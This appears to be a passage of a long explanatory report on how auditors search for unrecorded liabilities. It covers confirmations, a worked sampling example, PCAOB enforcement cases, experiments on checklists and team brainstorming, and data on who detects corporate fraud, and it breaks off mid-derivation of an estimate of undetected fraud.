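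Some debts build up over time and generally have no invoice or statement behind them. McGraw Hill's *Key Terms* calls these accrued liabilities and lists interest, taxes, rent, salaries and pensions among them. An auditor can look for them by working out what the company ought to owe. The McGraw Hill chapter gives the example of an invented clothing company's property taxes. The company owed €22,333 at the start of the year, added €235,245 in twelve monthly entries and paid €233,911, which leaves €23,667 at the end. The auditor traces the payments to the tax bills and considers whether the remaining balance is reasonable. If the bookkeeper had forgotten the December entry, the balance would have been only about €4,000, well under a month's tax, and an auditor who knew the monthly charge would probably ask why.

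Many suppliers send a monthly statement of everything a customer owes. The auditor compares the statement with the company's record for that supplier and looks for invoices that appear on only one of them. The auditor can also ask suppliers in writing to confirm what the company owes. According to the McGraw Hill glossary, a confirmation is high-quality evidence because someone outside the company creates it and sends it straight to the auditor.

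Textbooks disagree about how much confirmations contribute to completeness. *Audit Of Financial Statement Components*, a college e-book, says that confirming accounts payable is evidence that the debts exist and have the right value, but not that the list of debts is complete. The McGraw Hill chapter includes confirmations among the procedures for testing completeness and specifically mentions accounts with small or zero balances. Much of the difference probably depends on which suppliers the auditor writes to. An auditor who writes only to the suppliers with the largest recorded balances will tend to miss a supplier whose bills the company has left out, because its recorded balance is small.

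Suppose a company bought €2 million of steel from one supplier during the year, and its ledger shows that it owed that supplier nothing on 31 December. The company may have paid everything, or it may have left out the last two deliveries. An auditor's letter asking this supplier what it is owed is more likely to reveal a missing debt than a letter to a supplier with €900,000 already on the books. It also helps to leave the amount blank for the supplier to fill in, because a busy clerk may sign a letter that already states a figure without checking it. These letters can't find a debt to a supplier whose name appears nowhere in the company's records.

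**Bank confirmations.** The auditor needs a different source of evidence for loans, because a new loan produces no supplier invoice and may need no repayment for years. The auditor writes to the company's banks and asks them to confirm its accounts, its borrowings and any guarantees it has given. A bank's reply can show a loan that is missing from the ledger. But the auditor can write only to banks they know about, and the loan may come from a private lender or a shareholder. The check is also less reliable if the company, rather than the auditor, controls the letters.

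The PCAOB's *Order Instituting Disciplinary Proceedings, Making Findings and Imposing Sanctions* (2020) against the accounting firm Marcum describes how a client can interfere with its auditors' inquiries to lenders. A Chinese subsidiary of Marcum's client borrowed $17.2 million from a credit cooperative in 2013 and $20.9 million from a local bank in 2014. It passed all the money to a purchasing agent, which never delivered any goods. The auditors wrote to ask the lenders whether they knew about this and whether the subsidiary had kept to its loan terms. According to the order, management deleted important parts of the letters and the auditors accepted the changes. Management also told a junior auditor which people to see at each lender, and he collected the replies from them.

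Marcum settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $250,000 penalty. The auditors knew about these loans, so the case concerned their terms and not a missing debt. But if management can choose who answers at the bank and what the letter asks, it could just as easily block a question about other borrowing.

Boards usually have to approve large loans, guarantees and legal settlements, so the auditor reads the minutes of their meetings, including those held after year-end. Minutes can reveal a guarantee that requires payment only if another company fails to pay its debts. They do not help if a manager signed the guarantee without telling the board, or if the company does not give the auditor the relevant minutes.

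The auditor asks the company's outside lawyers to comment on the lawsuits and other claims they are handling. The lawyers may know about a claim that the finance department has not considered. But they can't comment on cases they aren't handling, and they may limit what they say to protect confidential advice to their client. The list of lawyers also comes from the company, so the auditor can check it against later payments. If the company paid an unlisted law firm in February, the auditor writes to that firm too.

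### A worked example

In this invented example, a company has a year-end of 31 December, and the auditor has set materiality at $1.0 million. In the weeks after year-end, the company makes 640 payments totalling $12.0 million. Most are for goods and services received in January or later, so they are not year-end debts.

The auditor checks the 30 largest payments, which total $7.0 million. One is a $420,000 payment for machine parts that arrived on 20 December, and the year-end accounts don't include the debt.

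The other 610 payments total $5.0 million. The auditor picks 40 of them, worth $320,000, and finds one unrecorded December bill for $9,600. This is 3% of the sample's value, and 3% of $5.0 million is $150,000. Auditors call this step projection, and the PCAOB standard requires it because the sample represents the payments that the auditor didn't check. The standard accepts several methods. For example, dividing $9,600 by the share of payments checked (40 out of 610) gives about $146,000. The $420,000 needs no projection because the auditor checked every payment in that group.

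The company also has a file of unentered invoices, which contains $310,000 of bills for goods and services received before year-end. Of these, $50,000 match payments among the 640, so the auditor removes them to avoid counting the same debts twice. That leaves $260,000.

| Source | What the auditor checks | Unrecorded debt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 largest later payments, $7.0 million | All of them | $420,000 |
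| 610 other later payments, $5.0 million | 40 payments | $150,000 (projected from $9,600) |
| Invoices not entered | All of them, with duplicates removed | $260,000 |
| Total | | $830,000 |
| Left before materiality of $1.0 million | | $170,000 |

The total is $170,000 below materiality, and that margin has to cover, among other things, the chance that the sample of 40 understated the unrecorded debt in the smaller payments. If the true rate there were 6.4%, the unrecorded debt in those payments would come to $320,000 and the total would reach exactly $1.0 million. At that rate, a sample of 40 would still contain no more than one unrecorded bill about 27% of the time, assuming the bills are all of similar size.

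The $170,000 also has to cover errors in every other account. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor sets a limit for each account, called tolerable misstatement, that allows for errors in the others. If the limit for supplier debts were $750,000, a total of $830,000 would already exceed it. In the standard's example, the auditor can accept a projected error of $10,000 against a limit of $50,000, but a projection close to the limit may leave too high a risk that the true error is larger.

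The auditor would therefore probably ask management to record the bills it found, which total $689,600 ($420,000, $9,600 and $260,000). That would leave about $140,000 of projected error in the payments that the auditor didn't check. The auditor would probably also revisit the risk assessment, because a company that missed a $420,000 delivery probably has weaker controls than the auditor assumed. Under the model, if control risk rises from 50% to 100%, the risk allowed for the tests of details falls from 10% to 5%. The number of clean items needed to rule out a 5% error rate then rises from 45 to 59.

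Now suppose the finance director also borrowed $15 million in the company's name from a private lender. The money went into an account that isn't in the books, and no interest or repayment is due for two years. The loan doesn't appear in the later payments, the purchases journal, the file of unentered invoices or the receiving reports, and no supplier knows about it. It won't appear in a bank's reply either, because the auditor has no reason to write to this lender. The worked example would still give $830,000 and miss the largest debt, which is 15 times materiality.

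### How auditors get the search wrong

The most common mistake in the search is starting from the wrong records. An auditor who picks items from the year-end list of supplier debts is testing whether those debts are real, even if the working paper is labeled a completeness test. Later payments are a suitable source, but an auditor who doesn't also ask for unpaid invoices can miss debts that are still outstanding. In the worked example, that auditor would have missed $260,000, nearly a third of the total.

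The records can also be incomplete. If the company provides the list of payments, someone may have removed a line. The auditor can check for this by comparing the list with the bank balance. Suppose a company had $3.0 million in the bank on 1 January, and then received $11.5 million and paid out $12.0 million according to its list. It should have $2.5 million left. If a statement that comes directly from the bank shows $2.3 million, the list may be missing $200,000 of payments. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* on journal entries, which covers firms that audit smaller public companies, includes failure to test whether the population of entries was complete among the common deficiencies its inspectors find. That deficiency concerns a different test, but there too the auditor may be selecting from a list that leaves out the entries that matter.

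Sometimes the auditor can't establish that the later records are complete. The previous auditor of Marcum's client resigned in August 2014. According to the PCAOB order, one reason was that it could not do enough work to determine whether it had a complete picture of transactions in China after year-end.

The auditor also has to decide how many weeks of later payments to check. If the period is too short, the auditor will miss December bills that the company pays in March. This is a bigger problem when the company is in financial trouble, because it is likely to pay late and has the most reason to hide debts. But a longer period means more work, and each added week usually turns up fewer old bills.

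Suppose the auditor in the worked example extends the period, which adds 1,220 small payments worth $10.0 million, none of them for December bills. About 15 unrecorded bills are now spread among 1,830 payments. A sample of 40 will contain none of them about 72% of the time, and the auditor will then project no error. If the sample contains one unrecorded bill of $9,600, the auditor will project 3% of $15.0 million, which is $450,000, although the true figure is still about $150,000. The auditor would do better to test the early weeks separately and more heavily, and to use unpaid invoices and supplier statements to look for bills that the company is slow to pay.

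The auditor may also plan the search and never do it. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, describes a PCAOB order in which the audit team planned a search for unrecorded liabilities but did neither that search nor any other test of whether supplier debts were complete. Fieldguide does not name the firm or give a date, so this is weak evidence for how the failure came about. Two identifiable cases show the same kind of failure in other parts of an audit.

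CAalley's *PCAOB permanently bars repeat offender* (2025), a repost of an Accounting Today article, reports that the PCAOB permanently barred the auditor Michael Studer, revoked his firm's registration and imposed a $20,000 penalty. According to the PCAOB, Studer entered sign-offs in the working papers for tests of journal entries and other procedures that his team had not done, and the audit did not properly test more than 96% of the client's reported revenue. Studer and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

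King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* describes a settled order from March 2025 against an audit partner in Colorado. She authorised audit reports for 2021 and 2022 although her team had not done some of the procedures meant to address critical audit matters, the matters an auditor found especially difficult to judge and must describe in the report.

If an auditor skips the search for unrecorded liabilities, the accounts look the same as they would after a search that found nothing. A skipped check of recorded invoices is easier to detect, because another auditor can later pick an invoice and find that the paperwork is wrong. To confirm that the search for unrecorded liabilities took place, a reviewer has to look in the working papers for evidence such as the list of payments and copies of the invoices, and can't rely on a signature next to the step.

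### Checking every record

Software can now compare every payment with its invoice, where auditors used to check a sample. In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted a package of amendments to deal with this kind of work, which it calls technology-assisted analysis. The package includes the amendments to AS 1105 that apply to calendar-year audits from 2026. According to the SEC's approval order in the Federal Register, the amendments clarify what counts as a test of details and specify what auditors must do when they use software to select items for further investigation. If an auditor uses one procedure for two purposes, such as assessing risk and testing a balance, the procedure has to achieve both. The amendments also put more emphasis on controls over the company's computer systems and on getting information in enough detail. In a search for unrecorded liabilities, that means data on individual payments,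 because a monthly total doesn't show which bills were paid.

In the worked example, if software could read the invoices behind all 610 smaller payments, the auditor would no longer need to project $150,000 from a single $9,600 bill or risk drawing an unrepresentative sample. If the software read the dates correctly and the invoices were genuine, the auditor would know how much unrecorded debt those payments settled.

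The software would miss anything that isn't in the payments, including the $260,000 of invoices that were filed but never entered and the $15 million loan that appears in no file. Under the PCAOB sampling standard, an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement. Full coverage removes sampling risk but does not reduce nonsampling risk, which includes the risk of searching the wrong records.

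The reliability of the data matters more when the auditor checks all of it, and this was the most disputed part of the amendments. The amendments added a paragraph on evaluating outside information, such as bank data, that a company passes to the auditor electronically. Five of the six organisations that commented to the SEC objected to it: KPMG, PwC, RSM, EY and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. They worried that an auditor would always have to test either each piece of information for changes or the company's controls over it. Some pointed out that a company may have no such controls because it never saw a material risk that someone would alter the data, and that many companies have no paper originals to compare with the electronic version.

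The SEC approved the amendments anyway. According to its order in the Federal Register, the new paragraph does not rule out a risk-based approach, source records can be electronic, and auditors don't have to test controls to establish that information is reliable. The SEC encouraged the PCAOB to publish more guidance, and the PCAOB's staff did so in October 2025.

The firms' objection is reasonable for most uses of outside data, where an altered figure will often conflict with something else. It is less convincing for the search for unrecorded liabilities, because software cannot flag a payment that someone has deleted from the bank file, so it makes sense to get the file directly from the bank. Even a complete file covers only the accounts the auditor knows about. If the software flags nothing, the company may have recorded all its debts, or it may have paid some from an account that isn't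 in the file.

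## Experiments on how auditors look for what is missing

Before choosing which records to search, an auditor has to think of the kind of debt that might be missing. Audit firms use checklists, questionnaires, standard lists of tests and team meetings to help. Researchers test these tools by giving the same case to several groups, each with a different tool, and comparing their answers.

The most direct test would be to give auditors a set of books with a large debt left out and count how many notice, but few if any published experiments do this. The closest ones ask people to judge an incomplete list, spot missing controls or think of ways a company could commit fraud, so any lesson about unrecorded liabilities is an inference from related tasks.

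### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the task and gives the figures. A group of 93 college students saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The researchers warned all the students that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility, and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

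Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other" and 39.0% under starting system, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other", but they put an average of 14.0% there. Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other" with the full tree | "All other" with the shortened tree | What it should have been |
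|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other", while students with the same shortened tree moved about 16%. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of the missing share, and the size of their advantage is uncertain because only 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one.

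The "should have been" column comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns. People may give any branch some share because it is on the page, in which case those who saw the full tree overestimated the minor causes. The experiment shows that the diagram changed the answers, but not which group's estimates were more accurate.

In a second study, the researchers found the same pattern. People who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failure from any cause to be less likely. If auditors respond the same way, a short list of the ways a debt can be left out of the accounts would make them overlook the unlisted ways and also lower their assessment of the overall risk. They might then decide that completeness needs little testing.

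Psychologists have disagreed about why people overlook what a fault tree leaves out. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, and each would call for a different remedy in an audit. If the cause is availability, people don't think of causes that nobody has named, and auditors need help generating ideas. If it is ambiguity, people are unsure where a branch ends and file a starter motor fault under "battery", so clearer headings would help. If it is credibility, people trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important, and a firm could tell its staff how incomplete its checklist is. But the warning in the car experiment suggests that a general notice is not enough.

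### What a checklist can gain and lose

A checklist can make an auditor more likely to consider the items on it and less likely to consider anything else. As a made-up example, suppose a debt can be left out of the financial statements in 20 ways and a firm's checklist names 15 of them. Without the list, an auditor considers each way half the time, or 10 ways on average. With it, the auditor considers 90% of the named ways but only 20% of the others, or 14.5 ways on average.

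If all 20 ways are equally likely, the checklist raises the auditor's chance of considering the right one from 50% to 72.5%. But a finance director who once worked for an audit firm may know what is on the list and avoid it. If there is only a 20% chance that the director uses a listed way, the auditor's chance with the checklist is 34%, lower than the 50% without it. With these figures, the checklist helps only if the chance that the director uses a listed way is above about 43%.

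Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors material from an SEC enforcement case involving fraud and asked them to assess the risk of fraud and design tests. Some had a standard risk checklist based on the categories in SAS 82, an earlier American standard on fraud, and others had none. The auditors with the checklist assessed the risk as lower, which Asare and Wright treat as a less effective diagnosis because the company was fraudulent.

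The lower assessments may have a cause other than neglect of unlisted risks. *Better Brainstorming* (Landis, Jerris and Braswell, 2008), an article for practising accountants, attributes them to people's tendency to give their own ideas more weight than ideas from someone else or from a list. On this account, an auditor who comes up with a cash shortage as a motive for fraud takes it more seriously than one who ticks it on a checklist. A checklist could therefore lower assessments in two ways, by making listed risks seem less serious or by making unlisted ones harder to think of.

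The experiment also used only a fraudulent company, so it could not test whether checklists make auditors worse at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones. If checklists lower every assessment by the same amount, they also save needless work at honest companies, and a firm would have to weigh that saving against the frauds it missed.

The auditors faced the same facts with different tools, so the comparison gives good evidence about how the tool affects judgement. It is weaker evidence about real audits, because researchers choose which clues go into a case, whereas a manager who hides a debt tries to remove the clues. Real audits also have deadlines, reviewers, and clients who answer late or not at all. A checklist's effect in practice could be larger or smaller than in any of these experiments.

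In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood asked senior auditors to assess fraud risk using information that was partly irrelevant. The dilution effect is people's tendency to give relevant facts less weight when irrelevant ones are present. Auditors using a decision aid, which was supposed to focus their attention, lowered their assessments in response to the irrelevant facts more than auditors without one.

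*Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* examined omissions more directly. Experienced auditors from one of the Big Four, the four largest accounting firms, used a checklist that shows whether a disclosure contains every required element. The checklist gives no information about whether the accounting itself is appropriate, but using it biased the auditors' judgements of whether aggressive accounting was acceptable. For instance, a note about a lawsuit could contain every required element while the company records no debt for a case it will probably lose. A fully ticked checklist might reassure an auditor who ought to challenge the missing debt. The researchers accept that such a checklist may well improve judgement about the disclosures it covers.

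### Where lists help

Questionnaires have a better record when auditors look for weak controls. Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006), in *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation*, found that questionnaires help auditors identify weaknesses in the design of a company's controls. They warned that auditors would lose this benefit by giving up questionnaires, which practitioners and standard setters seemed to be moving away from.

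If a form asks "Who matches deliveries to invoices?" and nobody does, the auditor has found a missing control. The auditor might not notice the gap when reading a description of the company's procedures that leaves out matching. A list of controls that ought to exist therefore helps auditors find missing ones, roughly as a reciprocal population helps them find unrecorded debts, provided the list doesn't come from the client.

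Auditors also seem to get much more from a control questionnaire when they complete it themselves than when they review a finished one. *Auditors' memory of internal control information* (Kopp and Bierstaker, 2006) compared audit seniors who completed a questionnaire with seniors who reviewed one that a colleague had completed. Those who completed it remembered significantly more about both strengths and weaknesses, and their assessments of control risk were comparable to those of managers in the same firm. Agreement with managers is only a proxy for accuracy.

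These findings can be consistent with Asare and Wright's. Most companies need similar controls over purchases, so a standard questionnaire covers most of what could be missing. Fraud varies more, and the person committing it can choose a method that isn't on the list. Using the invented figures above, control weaknesses are probably well over the 43% mark, and deliberate concealment may be under it.

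### Look before reading the client's version

The largest of these experiments also comes closest to the problem auditors face with omissions. In *Do Client-Prepared Internal Control Documentation and Business Process Flowcharts Help or Hinder*, Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2009) asked 395 experienced auditors to identify controls missing from a business process. The four conditions varied whether auditors received a flowchart of the process, and whether their control matrix, a grid for setting out the company's controls, was blank or already filled in by the client.

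Auditors with the flowchart and a blank matrix found significantly more missing controls than any other group. The other three groups did not differ, so the flowchart did not measurably help auditors who had the client's completed matrix, and the blank matrix did not measurably help auditors who had no flowchart.

A likely explanation is that the flowchart shows each step at which something could go wrong, and an auditor who has to fill in the grid must ask what control belongs there. An auditor who already has the client's grid can check that the listed controls make sense and feel that the job is done. Bierstaker and colleagues recommend that auditors receive the flowchart and finish their own evaluation before they read the client's documentation. American auditors must already work in roughly this order on the notes to the accounts, by first forming expectations about the necessary disclosures.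 The experiment supports that requirement, though it tested controls and not disclosures.

In an experiment, nobody fills in the client's grid to deceive the auditor. A manager who wanted to hide a gap could write a more persuasive grid, so looking first might help more in a dishonest company. But such a manager might also supply a misleading flowchart, and the auditor would lose the advantage.

Perols and Perols (2024), in *The impact of auditors creating flowcharts on auditors’ understanding*, compared flowcharts that auditors make themselves with written narratives. They believed theirs was the first study of how the choice between them affects auditors' understanding and evaluation of controls.

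### Thinking in teams

Auditors also try to think of unlisted risks by talking to each other. Since 2002, the American fraud standard SAS 99 has required audit teams to brainstorm about how a client could commit fraud. This looks like an odd choice because, according to Landis and colleagues, groups consistently come up with fewer distinct ideas than the same people working alone.

Carpenter (2007), in *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment*, found that audit teams produced fewer ideas overall than their members had produced individually beforehand, but more good ones, including some that nobody had thought of before the session. Teams also assessed the risk of fraud as higher than their members had, and the increase was greatest when fraud was present. This suggests that discussion helped auditors tell a fraudulent company from an honest one, rather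 than only making them more suspicious. Some of the improvement may come from a second look at the case, though, because the individual work came first.

The instructions a team receives also affect how many potential frauds it thinks of. *Impact of the type of audit team discussions* (Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa, 2009) compared teams that discussed a client without brainstorming guidelines with teams that had guidelines and teams that ran a pre-mortem. In a pre-mortem, people imagine how their plan could fail and look for its flaws. The teams with guidelines and the pre-mortem teams both thought of more potential frauds than the teams without guidelines, and the result held across several measures of quantity and quality. In a pre-mortem for missing debts, a team might imagine that a large loan has come to light six months after the audit, and ask where it was and why none of the planned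 tests found it.

Trotman and colleagues also found that auditors who listed more possible frauds thought fraud less likely. In the car experiment, people with longer lists thought failure more likely, but the researchers had written those lists. Auditors who struggle to think of a tenth fraud may take the difficulty as a sign that fraud is unlikely. Whatever the reason, a firm that judges its brainstorming by the number of ideas could make its auditors complacent.

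Auditors also identified more of the relevant fraud risks when they had to link warning signs and odd figures to management's goals, according to *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, a University of Georgia dissertation. This prompt may be especially useful for omissions, because a missing invoice can look like carelessness if no one asks who benefits from its absence. The warning signs auditors use most are less effective than some they use less, according to North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Best ‘Red Flags’ Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud*.

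Landis and colleagues suggest a compromise between lists and discussion, in which only the session leader has the checklist and the team is free to depart from it. Team members are then more likely to treat the risks as their own ideas. The suggestion follows reasonably from the finding on checklists, but they cite no experiment that tested it.

### From a suspicion to a test

Thinking of a risk is useful only if the auditor then plans a test that could detect it. Asare and Wright measured this step by comparing each auditor's planned tests with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. Auditors who started from a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of tests, designed less effective tests for the fraud than auditors who started without one, and they were no more willing to call in fraud specialists.

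In that experiment, a higher risk assessment didn't lead to better tests, although it went with a greater wish to consult specialists. An auditor can evidently be worried about a client without knowing what to do about it. An auditor worried about unrecorded debts, for example, might only take a larger sample from the ledger, where those debts don't appear.

Evidence from practising auditors is mixed. In a study by Jody Bellovary and Karla Johnstone that Landis and colleagues describe, auditors reported changing their audit plans after brainstorming. But PCAOB inspectors reported in 2007 that auditors were not investigating identified fraud risks thoroughly enough. The inspectors' evidence is probably stronger on this point, because they could check the audit files, while the auditors were describing their own work.

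## What audit records, inspections and fraud data show

In an experiment, researchers know what is missing because they wrote the case. Nobody knows how many omissions there are in real companies, so researchers count the ones that an auditor found during the audit, an employee or journalist found years later, or an inspector found by reading the audit file.

### Errors that auditors correct before publication

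When an auditor finds a missing bill and the company records it, the published accounts are right and outsiders never hear about the mistake. The only trace is in the audit firm's working papers, so researchers need the firm's cooperation to study such mistakes.

Evidence of this kind is old. *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2004) studied the misstatements that auditors found and what caused them. At that time, the last major study to link misstatements to computer systems used data from 1988. Older research attributed misstatements to incorrect manual calculations, overworked accounts staff, differences of judgement between managers and auditors, and failure to identify a transaction properly. The last of these is the most likely cause of a lost electricity bill. Better software has presumably reduced arithmetic errors,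 but it can't record a bill that nobody entered.

Even a recent study of working papers would probably understate how common omissions are. Suppose a company's books contain 20 false entries and omit 20 bills. The auditor checks half of the ledger but only a tenth of the records in which the missing bills would appear. On average, the working papers will show 10 false entries and 2 missing bills, although the two errors are equally common. If a firm concluded from its own files that omissions are rare and searched for them less, it would find even fewer.

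Caster, Massey and Wright (2000) argued in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* that researchers had paid little attention to why the errors auditors detect differ from those that actually occur. They proposed modelling how errors arise separately from how auditors detect them, and combining several research methods.

### Frauds that the SEC pursued

Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, read every accounting and auditing enforcement release that the SEC issued from 1998 to 2007 and identified 347 companies that the SEC accused of fraudulent reporting. COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations, commissioned the study.

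In 61% of the cases the company recorded revenue improperly, and in 51% it overstated assets. Only 18%, or about 62 companies, understated expenses or liabilities. The shares add up to more than 100% because many companies used several techniques.

The 18% is a poor measure of missing debts because it doesn't distinguish debts that nobody recorded from debts recorded at too low a figure. Beasley and colleagues also count a company that records running costs as assets under overstated assets, although its expenses are also too low. Their definition of fraud includes false or missing disclosures, but the summary of techniques gives no separate figure for them.

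Revenue fraud may have been more common than hidden debt, or only easier to prove. If regulators were about 3.4 times as likely to discover a revenue fraud as an understated liability, the two would have been equally common (61 ÷ 18 = 3.4). Some difference in detection is likely, because invented sales leave entries to check and hidden debts don't, but the data don't show how large it was. The SEC's choice of cases also affects the figures. Beasley and colleagues acknowledge that it has limited resources, may favour cases it expects to win, and sometimes concentrates on one industry or type of transaction. Most of the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

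Virtually all the companies had received an unqualified opinion on their last set of fraudulent accounts, and the largest audit firms had audited 79% of the companies. These figures don't show how often auditors miss fraud, because a fraud that an auditor stopped before publication would rarely have reached the SEC's list. The SEC named auditors in 23% of the cases where it named individuals, down from 29% in the earlier COSO study, which covered 1987 to 1997. It charged about 39% of the auditors it named with breaking the anti-fraud laws and the rest with lesser violations.

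Between their last clean accounts and their last fraudulent ones, 26% of companies the SEC accused of fraud changed auditors, compared with 12% of similar companies it had not accused. Of the accused companies, 79% had disclosed a transaction with a related party, compared with 71% of the others. Auditor changes are more useful for judging risk, because the difference in related-party transactions is small and most honest companies have such transactions too.

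### Who brings a fraud to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, asked who first exposed the frauds that became public. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. After removing suits that looked frivolous, they had 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find who had started the chain of events that exposed it. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower.

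"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" excludes the frauds that companies' own governance exposed, which leaves 152. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, industry regulators 13% and the media 13%. Auditors exposed 10.5%, about 16 cases, and the SEC 7%. Weighting each case by the fines and settlements that followed lowers the auditors' share to 7%.

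Employees had an advantage because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work. Auditors also see inside information, which makes their low share more surprising. Dyck and colleagues suggest that auditors may not see exposing fraud as their job. They quote the head of one of the four largest firms, who described an audit as a check on the accuracy of statements, based on information from the company. An auditor who holds that view will have particular trouble with omissions.

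Auditors may also have a reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client that year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. Some who exposed a fraud probably resigned, since an auditor's resignation can itself alert the public, so the gap isn't only due to clients punishing auditors.

After the auditing profession adopted SAS 99 in October 2002, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%. This is weak evidence that the new standard worked. Judging from the percentages, the later group had only about 40 frauds, of which auditors exposed about nine. The increase also came just after the Enron scandal, when auditors had other reasons to be more careful.

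The auditors' share is far lower in data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the cases, internal audit 15%, management review 13% and external audit about 2%.

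In 90% of these cases, though, someone stole or misused the employer's assets, and only 6% involved fraud in the financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, well below what many companies' auditors would consider material. In the smaller set of cases with detailed loss data, the median loss was $334,000 for frauds that external auditors found and $138,000 for those found through tips. This difference is roughly what one would expect if auditors look for large errors and ignore small ones, although external auditors found only 37 of those frauds.

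The ACFE figures include some information about omissions used to hide fraud. The culprit deleted or left out transactions in the accounting system in 12% of cases, and destroyed or withheld paper documents in 19%. Creating false paper documents was more common, at 39%. Suppliers provided 11% of the tips, which matters for unrecorded debts because a supplier knows what it is owed whatever the customer's ledger shows. The examiners chose which cases to submit, so these percentages don't describe fraud in general.

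### Why a low share doesn't show that audits fail

A detection share counts only frauds that got past the audit and later came to light. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see frauds that nobody catches, that someone stops early, or that managers never attempt because they expect to be caught.

Suppose 100 finance directors are tempted to hide a large debt. Fifty decide not to because they expect the auditor to find it. Another 30 try, but the auditor finds the debts before publication and the companies record them. The other 20 debts stay hidden in published accounts. Ten of these eventually come to light, and the auditor exposes one of them. The auditor's share of the exposed cases is 10%, although the audit prevented 80 of the 100 omissions.

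Suppose instead that the audit deters nobody and corrects nothing, so all 100 debts are hidden at first. If 50 later come to light and auditors expose five of those, the auditors' share is again 10%.

The share could therefore be the same whether the audit system is very good or nearly useless. To estimate what audits prevent, researchers would need to compare audited companies with similar unaudited ones, or measure how many omissions auditors correct before publication. The evidence for the second approach comes from the working papers, and it is old and depends on where the auditors looked.

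The figures do support the narrower conclusion that auditors seldom expose a fraud once it has got into published accounts. In the large American companies, employees, short sellers, journalists and industry regulators each exposed fraud more often than auditors did. Users of the accounts should therefore not expect a later audit to reveal a fraud that an earlier one missed.

### What inspections add

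Inspectors judge the auditor's work directly, whether or not anyone discovers a fraud. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed in its 2024 inspections, down from 46% in 2023. A deficiency counts towards this rate when inspectors think the firm did not have enough evidence to support its opinion, even if the accounts were right.

The PCAOB's deficiency rate doesn't measure the share of all audits that are deficient, because the PCAOB selects many audits for their risk. The rate also combines every kind of deficiency, so an audit with a badly tested estimate of property values counts the same as one in which nobody looked for unrecorded debts. Other regulators' headline results don't separate these failures either. Britain's Financial Reporting Council grades each audit it reviews as a whole, and the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators pools findings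 from many national inspectors.

Even a breakdown by account would not show exactly how many deficiencies concerned completeness. A deficiency in the audit of supplier debts might be a failure to test their completeness or a failure to check the amounts. To count completeness failings, someone would have to classify each finding by assertion.

Inspectors probably undercount omissions from financial statements. They can tell from the audit file that a team skipped its search for unrecorded liabilities, but if the team searched every bank account it knew about, the inspectors have no more reason than the team did to suspect another one. Inspections are therefore better evidence about skipped or careless work than about omissions that careful work would miss.

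### Estimating the frauds nobody found

None of these datasets includes omissions that nobody discovered. Zingales described the general problem to Fortune (2023): "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught." One way to estimate what went undetected is to find companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny and see how much more fraud turned up.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares 353 former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest accounting firms, with 2,404 other large companies. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. When it collapsed after the Enron scandal, these clients all had to find a new auditor, while journalists, short sellers and their own directors looked at them with suspicion. The paper counts only frauds that began before the end of November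 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred anyone from starting them.

The rate at which frauds come to light in any group is the rate at which companies commit fraud multiplied by the share that someone detects. The method needs two assumptions:

- Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies.
- After Enron, all the fraud at Andersen's former clients came to light.

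Under the first assumption, the rate of committing fraud cancels out when one group is divided by the other. Under the second, the share detected at Andersen's former clients is 100%. What remains is the share detected at companies under normal scrutiny:

share normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

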